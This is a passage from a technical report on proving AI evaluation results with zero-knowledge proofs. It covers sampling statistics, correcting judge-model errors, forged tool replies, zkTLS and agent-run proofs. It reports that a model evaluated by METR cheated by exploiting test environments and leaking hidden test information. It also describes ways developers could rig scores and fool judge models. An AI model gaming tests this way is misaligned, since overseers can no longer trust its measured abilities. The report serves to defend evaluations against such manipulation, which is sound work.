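With only one sample per question, the result depends heavily on chance. The rules can require k samples per question, with each seed derived from the suite's nonce, the question number and the sample number. Sable's formula doesn't include a sample number, so the auditor would have to add one or derive a separate nonce for each sample.

The rules must also define how to combine the k grades into a score. The average measures how often a single request succeeds. A developer can instead count a question as solved if *any* of the k answers is correct, which measures what a persistent user could get. With ten samples, a question with a 20 per cent success rate scores 20 per cent on the first measure and 89 per cent on the second. The second figure equals the result of grinding with ten tries, but reporting it is honest if the developer publishes k with the score.

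The score should come with a confidence interval, and the rules should fix its formula in advance. Let cᵢ be the number of correct answers to question i, for n questions with k samples each. The average score is Σcᵢ/(nk). If the questions are a random draw from a larger population, its standard error is

SE = √(V/n)/k, where V = (Σcᵢ² − (Σcᵢ)²/n)/(n − 1).

The 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 SE.

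Suppose an evaluation has 100 questions with ten samples each, and the model's average score is 50 per cent. If the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly every time, Σcᵢ² will be around 2,750 and the interval is about ±3 points. If it always solves half of the questions and never the other half, Σcᵢ² is 5,000 and the interval is about ±10 points. In the second case, extra samples add no information, so only more questions would narrow the interval. Anyone who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report ±3 points in both cases.

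The formula is unreliable when almost all grades are the same. If a model gives no dangerous answers, V is zero and the interval has no width, which clearly understates the uncertainty. For repeated samples of one request, the auditor can instead find the true rate q that would give a 5 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers. With 1,000 samples, (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives q of about 0.3 per cent, so the true rate could still be that high.

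These intervals are invalid if the developer chose the seeds, because the calculation assumes random draws. The proof needs little extra work to support the intervals. The developer can include Σcᵢ and Σcᵢ² in the proved result, and anyone can then calculate the score and its standard error from these two whole numbers without seeing the grade for any individual question.

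## Proving how open-ended answers were graded

The counts behind a score and its standard error come from the grader. If the answers, tests and grading rules are all public, the grading needs no proof because anyone can repeat it. Sable and FlashProve, for example, make the answers public. Even grading by a judge model then needs no proof if the model's weights are public and the rules fix its prompt and seed, because a sceptic can download the judge and run it on the same answers.

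A proof is needed when the developer has to keep the answers or the tests in the secret witness. Hiding the tests usually means hiding the answers too, because an answer often reveals the question. The proof then has to show that G(dᵢ, yᵢ) = gᵢ for every test. An auditor allowed to read everything could grade the answers instead, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

### Graders that follow fixed rules

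The simplest grader compares the answer with a reference. In the three-question suite every answer is a single token, and each token has a number, so the grader only has to check whether the difference d between two numbers is zero. Grades of 0 need proof as much as grades of 1, since a developer who wants to look harmless would like correct answers to count as wrong. The prover therefore supplies an extra number v, and the circuit requires

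g = 1 − d·v and d·g = 0.

If the answer is correct, d is 0 and the first equation gives g = 1. If the answer is wrong, the second equation forces g to be 0, so the first holds only if v = 1/d. For d = 5 and p = 17, v is 7, because 5 · 7 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) similarly uses inverses to prove that a secret logical formula doesn't contain certain terms.

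Longer answers need a rule for extracting the final answer. If the model writes "17 × 6 is 102, so the answer is 102", the rule might take the last number in the text. Inside the proof, the prover looks up the characters that each token stands for and shows that the rule picks out "102". The rule also has to cover cases where the model gives two answers, such as "Sn or Ti".

String comparison still fails when equivalent answers are written differently, such as 0.5 and 1/2. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judge models graded more accurately than a rule-based checker for mathematical answers. According to *CompassVerifier* (2025), the usual method is now to give a large language model the response and the reference answer and ask whether they match.

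For programming questions, the grader runs the code the model wrote against *unit tests*, which check the code's output for chosen inputs. A *zkVM* can prove this step because it runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) names RISC Zero and SP1 as zkVMs in production use. The model's code and the hidden tests would be secret inputs that match earlier commitments, and the number of tests passed would be the output.

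A test harness normally stops a program after a set time, such as ten seconds, but inside a zkVM the limit would have to be a number of instructions. If the model writes Python, the proof must also cover the Python interpreter, which executes many instructions for each line. The zkVM is also another large piece of software to trust. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline* warns that one wrong multiplication or faulty Merkle check in a zkVM's underlying library silently invalidates every proof.

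When a test asks for a mathematical proof in Lean, Lean's kernel grades the answer. A developer could run the kernel in a zkVM and keep the model's proof secret. The exact theorem has to come from the committed tests, since a model that could restate the theorem might prove an easier one.

### P4Bench and answers that are easy to check

Lean proofs are hard to find but easy to check. In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues build a benchmark from two other kinds of problem with this property. In *Boolean satisfiability*, the model has to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the formula is true. In the *discrete logarithm problem*, it has to find an exponent, such as the power of 3 that equals 13 modulo 17. Checking the answer, 4, takes two steps, since 3² = 9 and 9² = 81, which equals 13 modulo 17. With large numbers, the search becomes very long but checking stays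 quick.

P4Bench publishes its problems but keeps the answers secret to prevent them from leaking into training data. Benchmark owners usually keep everything private, so the public has to trust them to run the tests and report the scores. With P4Bench, a model provider submits a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check, that its answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues report that the benchmark separates frontier models by ability and that the proofs are practical to produce and check.

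These proofs show that the provider has a correct answer, but not how it got the answer. The provider could have used an ordinary solving program, a different model or a thousand attempts. To rule these out, it would also have to prove that the committed model produced that answer from a seed the provider couldn't choose.

A low P4Bench score is also weak evidence, because a provider can withhold correct answers and the scheme can't prove that a model failed. The scheme is therefore more useful for showing that a model has an ability than for showing that it lacks one. It also requires answers that can be checked mechanically with little computation, which rules out informal mathematical arguments. *CapBencher* pursues a similar goal without cryptography, by publishing a benchmark but not fully disclosing its correct answers.

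### Running a judge inside the proof

For essays, medical advice or research reports, the developer can run a judge model and prove its computation in the same way as the tested model's. The developer has to commit to more than the judge's weights:

| Part of the judge | What the developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Weights and number format | Switch to a more generous judge |
| Prompt | Ask for leniency |
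| Rubric (the list of criteria) | Drop a criterion that the model fails |
| Seed, temperature and number of votes | Repeat the judgement until it passes |
| Length limit and stop tokens | Cut the judge's text before its verdict |
| Parsing rule | Read "partly correct" as a pass or a fail, as convenient |

The parsing rule turns the judge's text into a grade. It should also specify the grade for an unreadable verdict, because a developer may be able to train a model whose answers cause the judge to produce unreadable verdicts.

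The proof must also tie the judge's input to the answer that the tested model produced. Otherwise a developer could prove that the model wrote a bad answer, prove that the judge approved a good one, and present the two proofs together. If both models use the same tokens, the prover can commit to the answer once and use that commitment in both computations. If they don't, "102" may be a single token for one model and two tokens, "10" and "2", for the other. The prover then has to show that both lists of tokens spell the same characters, and that the judge's list is the standard way to split them, since an unusual split could change the verdict.

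The closest existing system, *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), proves the output of *reward models*, which read a prompt and a response and return a single quality score. Liao, Xi and colleagues first tested an ordinary proof of a model's computation on two very small models. The proof remained valid after they changed the request, the model commitment, the numerical settings or the verifier's identity, reordered the parts of the proof, or replayed an old result, because none of these were part of the proved statement. VRMaaS includes them all in the proved statement and rejected every such change.

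However, Liao and colleagues state that its proof starts after the software has split the text into tokens and looked up their vectors. A dishonest provider could therefore publish the hash of one answer and give the scorer the vectors of another. An evaluation with secret answers would need to prove those steps too. Auditors also see some values computed from the weights, which is harmless only if the judge's weights are public.

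In the developers' own tests on one graphics processor, a proof took from 49.8 seconds for a scorer with 1 billion weights and a 256-token text to 206.1 seconds for a scorer with 8 billion weights and a 512-token text. Checking a proof took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. At the slower rate, proofs for 1,000 answers would take about 57 hours. Showing that the computation used the committed weights took about three quarters of the 206 seconds.

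Judging long outputs takes much more computation. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding sessions averaging 49,400. A judge that checks a coding session of that length against 20 criteria, one at a time, reads almost a million tokens. It can check several criteria in one pass, but Peng and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy. A majority vote over repeated judgements raises accuracy, but each extra vote helps less than the one before and needs its own proof.

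The developer also needs a copy of the judge, because the prover must hold everything it computes with. This rules out most commercial judge models. Their owners could run the judge and produce the proof themselves, but they would then see the secret answers.

### A correct computation of a wrong grade

A proof of the judge's computation shows that the committed judge gave the reported verdicts. It can't show that the verdicts were right.

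Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers deserve to pass, and the judge passes 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It then passes 90 good answers and 45 bad ones, so a third of its passes are wrong, and the proved score is 13.5 per cent when the true score is 10 per cent.

The share of real passes that the judge recognises is its *sensitivity*, q₁, here 0.90. The share of failures that it rejects is its *specificity*, q₀, here 0.95. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's expected pass rate is

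p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.10, the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low true rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the two errors cancel at a true rate of one third. A model that never succeeds would still score 5 per cent, and one that always succeeds would score 90 per cent. A different judge could understate a dangerous ability even when the true rate is low, which may seem less safe than overstating it. If that judge recognises only half of the real passes and never passes a failure, the model with a true rate of 10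 per cent scores 5 per cent.

### How many answers people must grade

To use the correction, someone has to estimate q₀ and q₁ by grading a sample of answers by hand and comparing the results with the judge's. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and passes in the human-graded sample. Suppose experts grade 200 further answers from the same model and find 180 failures and 20 passes. The 95 per cent interval is then about ±4.5 points around the corrected score of 10 per cent.

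The experts' grades alone would give a slightly narrower interval. If 10 per cent of 200 randomly chosen answers pass, the interval is about ±4.2 points. Lee and colleagues identify the conditions under which a corrected judge beats human grading alone, and low pass rates with a few false passes can fail to meet them.

A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same 200 labels. It adjusts the experts' pass rate according to how the judge's pass rate on those 200 answers differs from its rate on the other 1,000. With the best adjustment, the interval in this example shrinks to about ±3 points. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because PPI++ can be wrong if the human-graded answers aren't typical of the rest. In a committed evaluation, the auditor can avoid this by choosing the answers for human grading at random from the committed answers.

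Secrecy makes the sampling harder, but it can still be done. The developer first commits to every answer. The auditor then picks 200 at random, and the developer shows only those to experts with the necessary clearance. The experts publish how often they agreed with the judge on passes and on failures. Outsiders can use these rates to correct the proved score, though they have to trust the experts' grades.

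Too few labels can make a corrected rate meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one dataset, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a sounder basis, with 70 cases for sensitivity and 94 for specificity, and its intervals included the uncertainty in both estimates. But it also applied these error rates to comparisons between human reviewers, which weren't in its labelled sample, and it acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the rates hold there.

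A judge's error rates can change with the model that wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator in the correction, q₀ + q₁ − 1, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one point into an error of about eleven. When Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on one model and used them for both, one comparison ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. A regulator therefore can't measure a judge's error rates once and reuse the correction for every developer.

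### How well judges perform

On short factual answers, judges can agree almost perfectly with people. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator graded 50 answers from each model for each of three question types and agreed with the judge 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

Long outputs are harder to grade. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges on 2,458 cases, in which the judge decides whether an output meets one criterion. They scored each judge by the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best judge scored 94.7 per cent on research reports, and another scored 89.4 per cent on coding sessions. Human annotators aren't perfect either, since two groups working separately agreed on 90.4 per cent of the criteria.

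The best judges in this test were closed commercial models. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of about the size Sable can prove, scored 89.8 on research reports but only 74.0 on coding. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller open model, scored 51.6 and 61.7. A developer who wants a judge inside the proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate one.

Rewriting the judge to use whole numbers introduces further errors. Liao and colleagues compared their scorers with the originals on 200 pairs of responses at each setting. The two versions preferred the same response in 93.5 to 99 per cent of pairs, and agreed less often on longer texts. The human-graded sample should therefore be used to measure the whole-number version of the judge.

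A judge's average accuracy can also hide a large difference between its error rates on good and bad answers. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports tests of 14 models as judges of written feedback. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96 per cent of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25 per cent of the time. If a judge had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, a model with a true pass rate of 10 per cent would get a proved score of about 77 per cent.

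Judges may also favour their own answers, a tendency that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found this bias in every judge it tested, all of which process images as well as text. Judges built on the Qwen family also tended to favour one another's answers.

These results are hard to interpret, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that try to separate bias from quality, including one that found judges favoured their own model family even with a detailed rubric. The bias doesn't always appear. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge was slightly stricter on its own vendor's output, though the comparison used only 14 items. The auditor should still avoid a judge from the developer's own model family where possible,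 and measure the judge's errors on the tested model's answers.

A judge model can pass an answer that doesn't do the task. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports nearly empty responses that a range of judges accepted as correct, and introduces new judges trained to resist them. To stop a developer from training a model to exploit one judge's weakness, the rules could name several judges and use the auditor's nonce to pick one after the developer has committed to the weights. Human grading of a random sample would expose the exploit if the model used it often.

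### When the grading rule decides the result

Even if every verdict is correct, evaluators must still decide what should count as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently, faced this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

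The same runs gave three very different results:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

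A developer could have proved any of these results, so a committed evaluation needs rules, set before the run, for how to detect cheating and how to count it. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a hidden test suite. If its final code then passed those tests, a zkVM would correctly prove that it passed. The grader has to examine the whole transcript to notice the cheating, and nobody can list every exploit in advance. A judge model could look for new ones, but its errors would then affect the result.

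For each range of task lengths, the proof can at least release how many runs succeeded honestly, how many succeeded but were flagged by the grader for cheating, and how many failed. Readers can then calculate the result under each rule for counting flagged runs, as METR did. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the developer should commit to those too.

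## Proving tool responses and external data in agent evaluations

An AI agent works in turns. The model writes text, which may include a request to use a tool such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The harness carries out the request and adds the tool's response to the transcript, and the model continues from there. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) describes the model as a function that takes the transcript so far and returns text and a set of tool requests.

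An agent's transcript mixes tokens the model generated with tokens it received as input, such as tool replies. A proof of the model's computation covers only the tokens the model generated. In Sable, for example, everything before the answer counts as the prompt, and the proof shows what the model generated after that prompt. The verifier can read the prompt, including any tool replies in it, but can't tell whether a tool sent them.

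### How a forged reply changes the score

Suppose the model in the three-question suite has a search tool. On the last question it searches for the symbol for tin and gets the reply "Tin (Sn) is a soft metal", which raises the probability of "Sn" from 0.55 to 0.98. A developer can lower the score by replacing the reply with a page about titanium, so that the model will probably answer "Ti", or raise it by writing the correct answer into a reply that didn't contain it. The proof is valid in every case because the committed weights do give that answer after that text.

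Fake error messages are harder to notice because, in the transcripts, they look like the result of an unreliable network. If a model completes 90 per cent of its tasks when the tools work and 30 per cent when they fail, a developer who inserts errors into half of the tasks lowers the score to 60 per cent.

Forged replies also make seed grinding possible again. In an agent run, each turn's prompt includes all the earlier replies, so adding a space to one reply changes the seed that Sable derives for the next turn. The auditor can't fix these prompts in advance, so the seeds should depend on the auditor's nonce, the task number and the turn number, but not on the replies.

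To rule out forged replies, the proof has to show four things for every turn j:

1. the model with weights W wrote yⱼ after the transcript hⱼ;
2. yⱼ contains the tool request aⱼ;
3. the tool answered aⱼ with rⱼ;
4. the harness built the next transcript hⱼ₊₁ from hⱼ, yⱼ and rⱼ by the committed rules.

Reading tool requests and assembling transcripts are ordinary calculations on text. The evidence for a tool's reply depends on the reply's source. Most of the cost estimates here are from Grigor and colleagues.

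| Evidence for the reply | What it proves | Whom the verifier trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tool in a zkVM | A published program gives this reply | The zkVM's makers and the tool's programmers | About 100 to 10,000 times the normal running time |
| zkTLS | A particular web server sent this reply | The notary and the server's owner | About 2 to 5 times a direct request |
| Evaluator's signature | The evaluator's environment sent this reply | The evaluator | One signature check per reply, plus the servers |
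| Attested sandbox | Code with a known hash gave this reply | The chip maker and whoever inspected the code | About 1 to 1.3 times the normal running time |

Grigor and colleagues prove that if the evidence for every part of a run is sound, the evidence for the whole run is sound too, but only against attackers that every part can withstand. For example, if the model has a cryptographic proof but a search tool relies on secure hardware, anyone who can break the hardware can falsify the score.

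### Tools that the prover can run again

Calculators, compilers and test programs give the same output for the same input. If the program and the request are public, a sceptic can run the tool again. If they are secret, the developer can run the tool in a zkVM and prove that the committed program gave the committed reply.

Most coding tools also keep state between turns, so a file that the agent edits in turn 3 affects the tests it runs in turn 9. If Sⱼ is the state of the files, each turn computes (Sⱼ₊₁, rⱼ) = f(Sⱼ, aⱼ). The developer commits to the files in a Merkle tree and proves each step from one state to the next. Without these proofs, the developer could run the tests on a different copy of the files. The rules also have to specify anything that normally varies between runs, such as clock readings, random numbers and the order in which parallel jobs finish.

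As in grading, a bug in the zkVM can lead a verifier to accept a false claim, and so can a bug in the tool's own program. According to the security company zkSecurity, outsiders may never find out what went wrong, because they see only commitments and a few openings that look like nonsense numbers. The method is also slow. At the estimated rates, a test run that normally takes 10 seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours to prove.

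### Web data and the split key

A zkVM can't recompute what a website sent, because the developer doesn't have the website's server. A recording of the connection doesn't prove what the website sent either. Websites encrypt their traffic with TLS, a protocol in which the browser and the server first agree on secret keys. Each message carries a tag, computed with a key, that shows nobody changed the message on the way. But the browser has the same keys as the server, so whoever controls the browser can compute a valid tag for a fake reply.

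zkTLS prevents this by never giving the developer the whole key. In TLSNotary, an open-source system, the developer and a second party called the *notary* jointly play the part of the browser. As TLSNotary's *Key Exchange* explains, each holds one share of a secret number, and the two shares add up to the number that the server holds. They use *multi-party computation*, which lets people calculate with their secret shares without showing them to each other, to encrypt requests and process replies. The server sees an ordinary connection and needs no changes.

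As a simplified example, suppose the key is 9, the developer's share is 5 and the notary's share is 4, and the tag is the key times the message, with all arithmetic modulo 17. If the server's reply is 6, its tag is 9 · 6 = 54, which is 3 modulo 17. To claim that the reply was 7, the developer needs the tag 9 · 7 = 63, which is 12. It can compute its own part, 5 · 7 = 1, but it also needs the notary's part, 4 · 7 = 11. In this example the developer could find the key by dividing 3 by 6, but real tags use much more complicated formulas that prevent this.

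At the end of the session, the notary signs a commitment to the messages. The notary sees only encrypted data, so passwords and secret prompts stay private. The developer can reveal parts of the conversation or prove in zero knowledge that the committed reply matches the tokens in the model's transcript.

DECO, one of the first protocols of this type, splits less of the key. *Discussion on a zkTLS method* describes a version in which the developer gets the full encryption key and splits only the key for the authentication tags with the notary. The developer can then read replies without the notary's help but can't forge them. It has to commit to the replies before the notary reveals its share of the tag key.

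A notary and developer who collude can forge anything, because together they hold the whole key. In a committed evaluation, the auditor could act as notary. That would convince the auditor, but outsiders would have to trust it. Grigor and colleagues mention public notaries run by independent organisations, such as the Ethereum Foundation, and groups of parties that share the notary's role. The notary's program can also run inside secure hardware, which made sessions about 12 per cent slower in their tests.

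The time that notarising adds to a call depends mainly on the amount of data. Grigor and colleagues sent 500-byte requests to five commercial language models and received replies of about 1 kilobyte. The first notarised call took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct one. By the 32nd round, a notarised call took 2 to 8 times as long, because each request included the conversation so far. A search tool usually doesn't need the earlier conversation, so the slowdown should stay closer to that of the first call.

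Large pages are a bigger problem. The researchers' own notaries allowed 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and the public one allowed only 16 kilobytes of replies. Primus Labs, which sells zkTLS tools, uses a different design that passes the encrypted traffic through a proxy. It says it can prove a 200-kilobyte image from ChatGPT within two minutes.

Developers can notarise a model's answers in the same way. *TessPay* (2026) does this for agents that earn money by completing tasks. However, the notary's signature shows only that the company's server sent the answer, not which weights produced it. An evaluation of secret weights therefore still needs a proof of the model's computation.

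### Environments that the evaluator runs

The auditor can avoid notaries by running the tools itself. The agent sends its requests to the auditor's server, which signs each reply with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the reply has to stay secret, the developer can include this check in the zero-knowledge proof.

The signature has to cover the request as well as the reply, or the developer could present the reply to one request as the reply to another. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a signed record with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the request and reply. For an evaluation, the auditor should add the task number, the turn number and a hash of the previous receipt, so that the developer can't drop or reorder replies.

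In *Tool Receipts*, the program that operates the agent holds the signing key. This prevents the model from inventing tool calls, but a developer who controls that program could still do so. The system also signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. An auditor should use public-key signatures and hold the private key.

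An auditor who runs the server can also count attempts, because a developer who abandons a task and starts again has to open a new session, which leaves a record. zkTLS and zkVM proofs don't reveal such retries by themselves. The disadvantages are that the auditor sees every tool call the model makes, and has to pay for the servers and protect them.

### Sandboxes with hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor signs an *attestation*, a statement containing a hash of the program. A developer could run the test sandbox in an enclave and attach an attestation to the sandbox's replies. This is much faster than using a zkVM, but Grigor and colleagues note that attackers have extracted secret keys from such hardware.

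A hash identifies the code but doesn't show what the code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that an auditor inspect secret code once and publish the findings with the hash. Anyone who trusts the auditor can then rely on every attested output with the same hash.

The sandbox also has to prove its identity to the agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) discusses tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In one security benchmark, attackers could easily impersonate those servers that lacked hardware attestation.

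Combining a proof for the model with an enclave for the tools makes more sense if the auditor, not the developer, owns the machine with the sandbox. The weights then stay with the developer, and the attestation lets outsiders check which sandbox the auditor used. If the developer runs the enclave, one objection is that a verifier who trusts it for the tools might as well trust it for the model and skip the computationally heavy proof.

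### zkAgent

In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) combine the proof of the model's computation and the evidence for tool replies into one proof of a complete agent run. They designed it for users of a hosted agent, whose provider might substitute a cheaper model or invent tool replies. A developer could cheat in the same ways to change an evaluation score.

The system proves the whole transcript in a single pass, which works because attention is causal. Suppose a transcript has a three-token prompt, a two-token tool request, a four-token tool reply and a one-token answer. The prover runs the model over the first nine tokens. The scores at positions 3 and 4 must lead to the request, and the scores at position 9 must lead to the answer. The scores at positions 5 to 8 don't matter, because the tool supplied the tokens that follow them.

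Those four tokens need separate evidence. zkAgent ties each tool reply to a smaller proof, using zkTLS for data from a web service or a zkVM for a program. Every token after the prompt then has to come from the committed model or an authenticated tool, so the developer can't insert its own text. A Sable proof covers one prompt and one answer, so a run with 30 turns would need 30 proofs, each covering the earlier turns again.

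In the single pass, a later tool reply could change the model's results at earlier positions if the rounding scale depended on the largest number in the transcript, so zkAgent chooses its scales from the weights alone. Wang and colleagues also say that an honest prover can always complete the proof in zkAgent, which they say is not true of Sable.

For a 512-token transcript on GPT-2, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total, and checking took 0.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that proving was 767 times faster than with zkGPT, which would need 4,361 seconds for checking. They also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds. These are the team's own measurements, from a preprint submitted to the USENIX Security conference and still under review in April 2026.

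At the GPT-2 rate, 99.74 seconds is enough for about 250 tokens. The coding sessions that Peng and colleagues used to test judge models averaged 49,400 tokens, which would take about 5.5 hours at that rate. GPT-2 couldn't produce such a session anyway, because its context window holds only 1,024 tokens.

Current agents also use much larger models. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the faster and cheaper model in its family, has 284 billion and uses 13 billion per token, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026). If proving time grew in proportion to the weights in use, zkAgent would need about 42 seconds per token, and the average coding session would take 24 days on the same equipment. The actual time would be longer because the computation for attention grows with the square of the transcript's length.

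Faster methods exist for proving the model's own computation. Solberg measured a proving time of 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU, but that proof neither hides the weights nor authenticates tool responses.

### Genuine replies can still mislead

A notary's signature shows where a text came from but does not show that the text is true. If a web page gives the wrong boiling point and the model repeats it, every proof will be valid even though the answer is wrong. It may be fair to count this error against the model in a test of how well it judges its sources, but it is less fair in a test of chemistry.

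The developer may also own the server. It could register a new domain, publish the answers there, and use zkTLS to produce a valid proof that its server sent them. Grigor and colleagues explicitly assume that servers behave honestly and don't collude with whoever runs the agent. The rules could list permitted websites, but a developer could still edit a public wiki, and some developers own major websites, as Google does with its search engine.

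Websites also change between runs. A page that helped one model in March may have disappeared by April, or someone may have posted the benchmark's answers online. Two proved scores from different dates are therefore hard to compare, even if both developers were honest.

A dishonest developer could collect genuine replies over several weeks and use whichever version suits it. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent the reuse of old proofs, and suggest cryptographic timestamps or a public randomness beacon. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) ties each proof to a request nonce and to the action it is meant to authorise. An auditor could similarly release a nonce for the evaluation and require proof that each connection took place afterwards. The developer could still repeat a request after that, so the rules should also specify which reply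 counts.

### Proving the harness

Since the choice of harness can change a score, the developer has to commit to the harness code before the run and prove that the run used it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes how to do this in a zkVM. In each turn, the program checks the zkTLS evidence for replies from outside sources, reads the requested action from the model's text, runs the tool, and computes a hash of the new state. The next turn starts from that hash and verifies the previous proof, so the last proof covers the entire run.

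This system gets the model's text from a remote service, so it proves the harness's work but not the model's computation. An evaluation would have to link this system's proof to one like Sable's by showing that both refer to the same text. Song plans for some of this in FlashProve-Next, whose formal statement includes tool calls, hidden prompts and encrypted links between the turns of a conversation.

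Many harnesses delete or summarise older turns when a transcript gets too long for the model. The model then generates its next tokens from a different, shorter text, so the prover has to start a new pass. It must also prove that the harness shortened the text according to the rules. Otherwise, a developer might remove the task's instructions to lower the score, or remove a misleading tool reply to raise it.

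If the rules let the agent repeat a failed search up to three times, the proof must count the retries, include the failures, and show that the harness stopped at the limit. Otherwise the developer could repeat a search until it succeeded and leave out the failures, much as in seed grinding. Fixing the model's seed doesn't prevent this, because a live website can give a different reply each time. The chain of hashes doesn't prevent it either, because it shows only that the submitted run is complete, and the developer could have made other runs in private.

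Some harnesses let a model start *sub-agents*, which are more copies of a model that work on parts of the task. Each sub-agent has its own transcript, and its final report enters the main transcript like a tool reply. That reply is backed by another proof of a model's computation, so the run becomes a tree of proofs. If several sub-agents work at once, the order in which they finish can change what the main model reads. The rules could fix the order of the reports by numbering the sub-agents. Grigor and colleagues formalize only a single model with tools that run one after another, and they leave parallel and hierarchical agents to future work.

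### Recorded and simulated environments

An auditor can replace live websites with recorded replies. Before the evaluation, the auditor sends likely requests to the real services, stores the replies, and cryptographically commits to the whole collection. The developer then only has to prove that each reply in the transcript is the recorded reply to that request. This needs no notary, and every model gets the same information.

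Agents make requests nobody expected. Even if each request has a 95 per cent chance of being in the collection, an agent that makes 20 requests has only a 36 per cent chance of finding all of them. When a request is missing, the environment has to return something like "page not found". A model that searches in unusual ways will then score lower than it would on the real web, so a test of dangerous abilities will look more reassuring than it should.

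*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses recordings to check the model instead of the tools. A verifier reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs. In a more private version, a zero-knowledge proof shows only that the original and rerun outputs are similar enough, and only one chosen auditor can check it. That proof covers the comparison but not the rerun, so a dishonest developer could supply two matching texts that the declared model never produced. If a trusted service does the rerun instead, it needs access to the model.

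A simulated environment can respond to requests that nobody recorded. This suits many coding tasks because a computer with a fixed set of files and no internet connection is a realistic place to write software. The evaluator can run the environment and sign its replies, or the developer can prove the environment's execution in a zkVM. Simulating a customer or a colleague usually requires another language model, whose computation the developer would also have to prove, as with a judge model. A simulated customer may also be easier to persuade than a real one, and proving that the simulation ran correctly doesn't correct for that.

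## What the proofs cost at billion-parameter scale

Tool replies, judge models and sub-agents all add tokens that a developer has to prove. The time needed to prove each token has fallen steeply. At the 2024 rate, one machine would have needed about 88 years to prove a million tokens from a model with 250,000 weights. At the rate Solberg measured for Sable, one graphics processor (GPU) would need a little over six hours to prove a million tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. Part of the gain comes from using a GPU, and Sable also leaves out the protection that secret weights need.

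### Measurements so far

The figures below come from the teams that built the systems, except those for zkLLM, which come from Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses zkLLM as a baseline and links to its public code, which suggests that they ran it themselves. The FlashProve figures are Anthropic's, as reported by Help Net Security and Solberg.

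| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights | Covers every token of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | one run of the model | GPU | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | yes | no |
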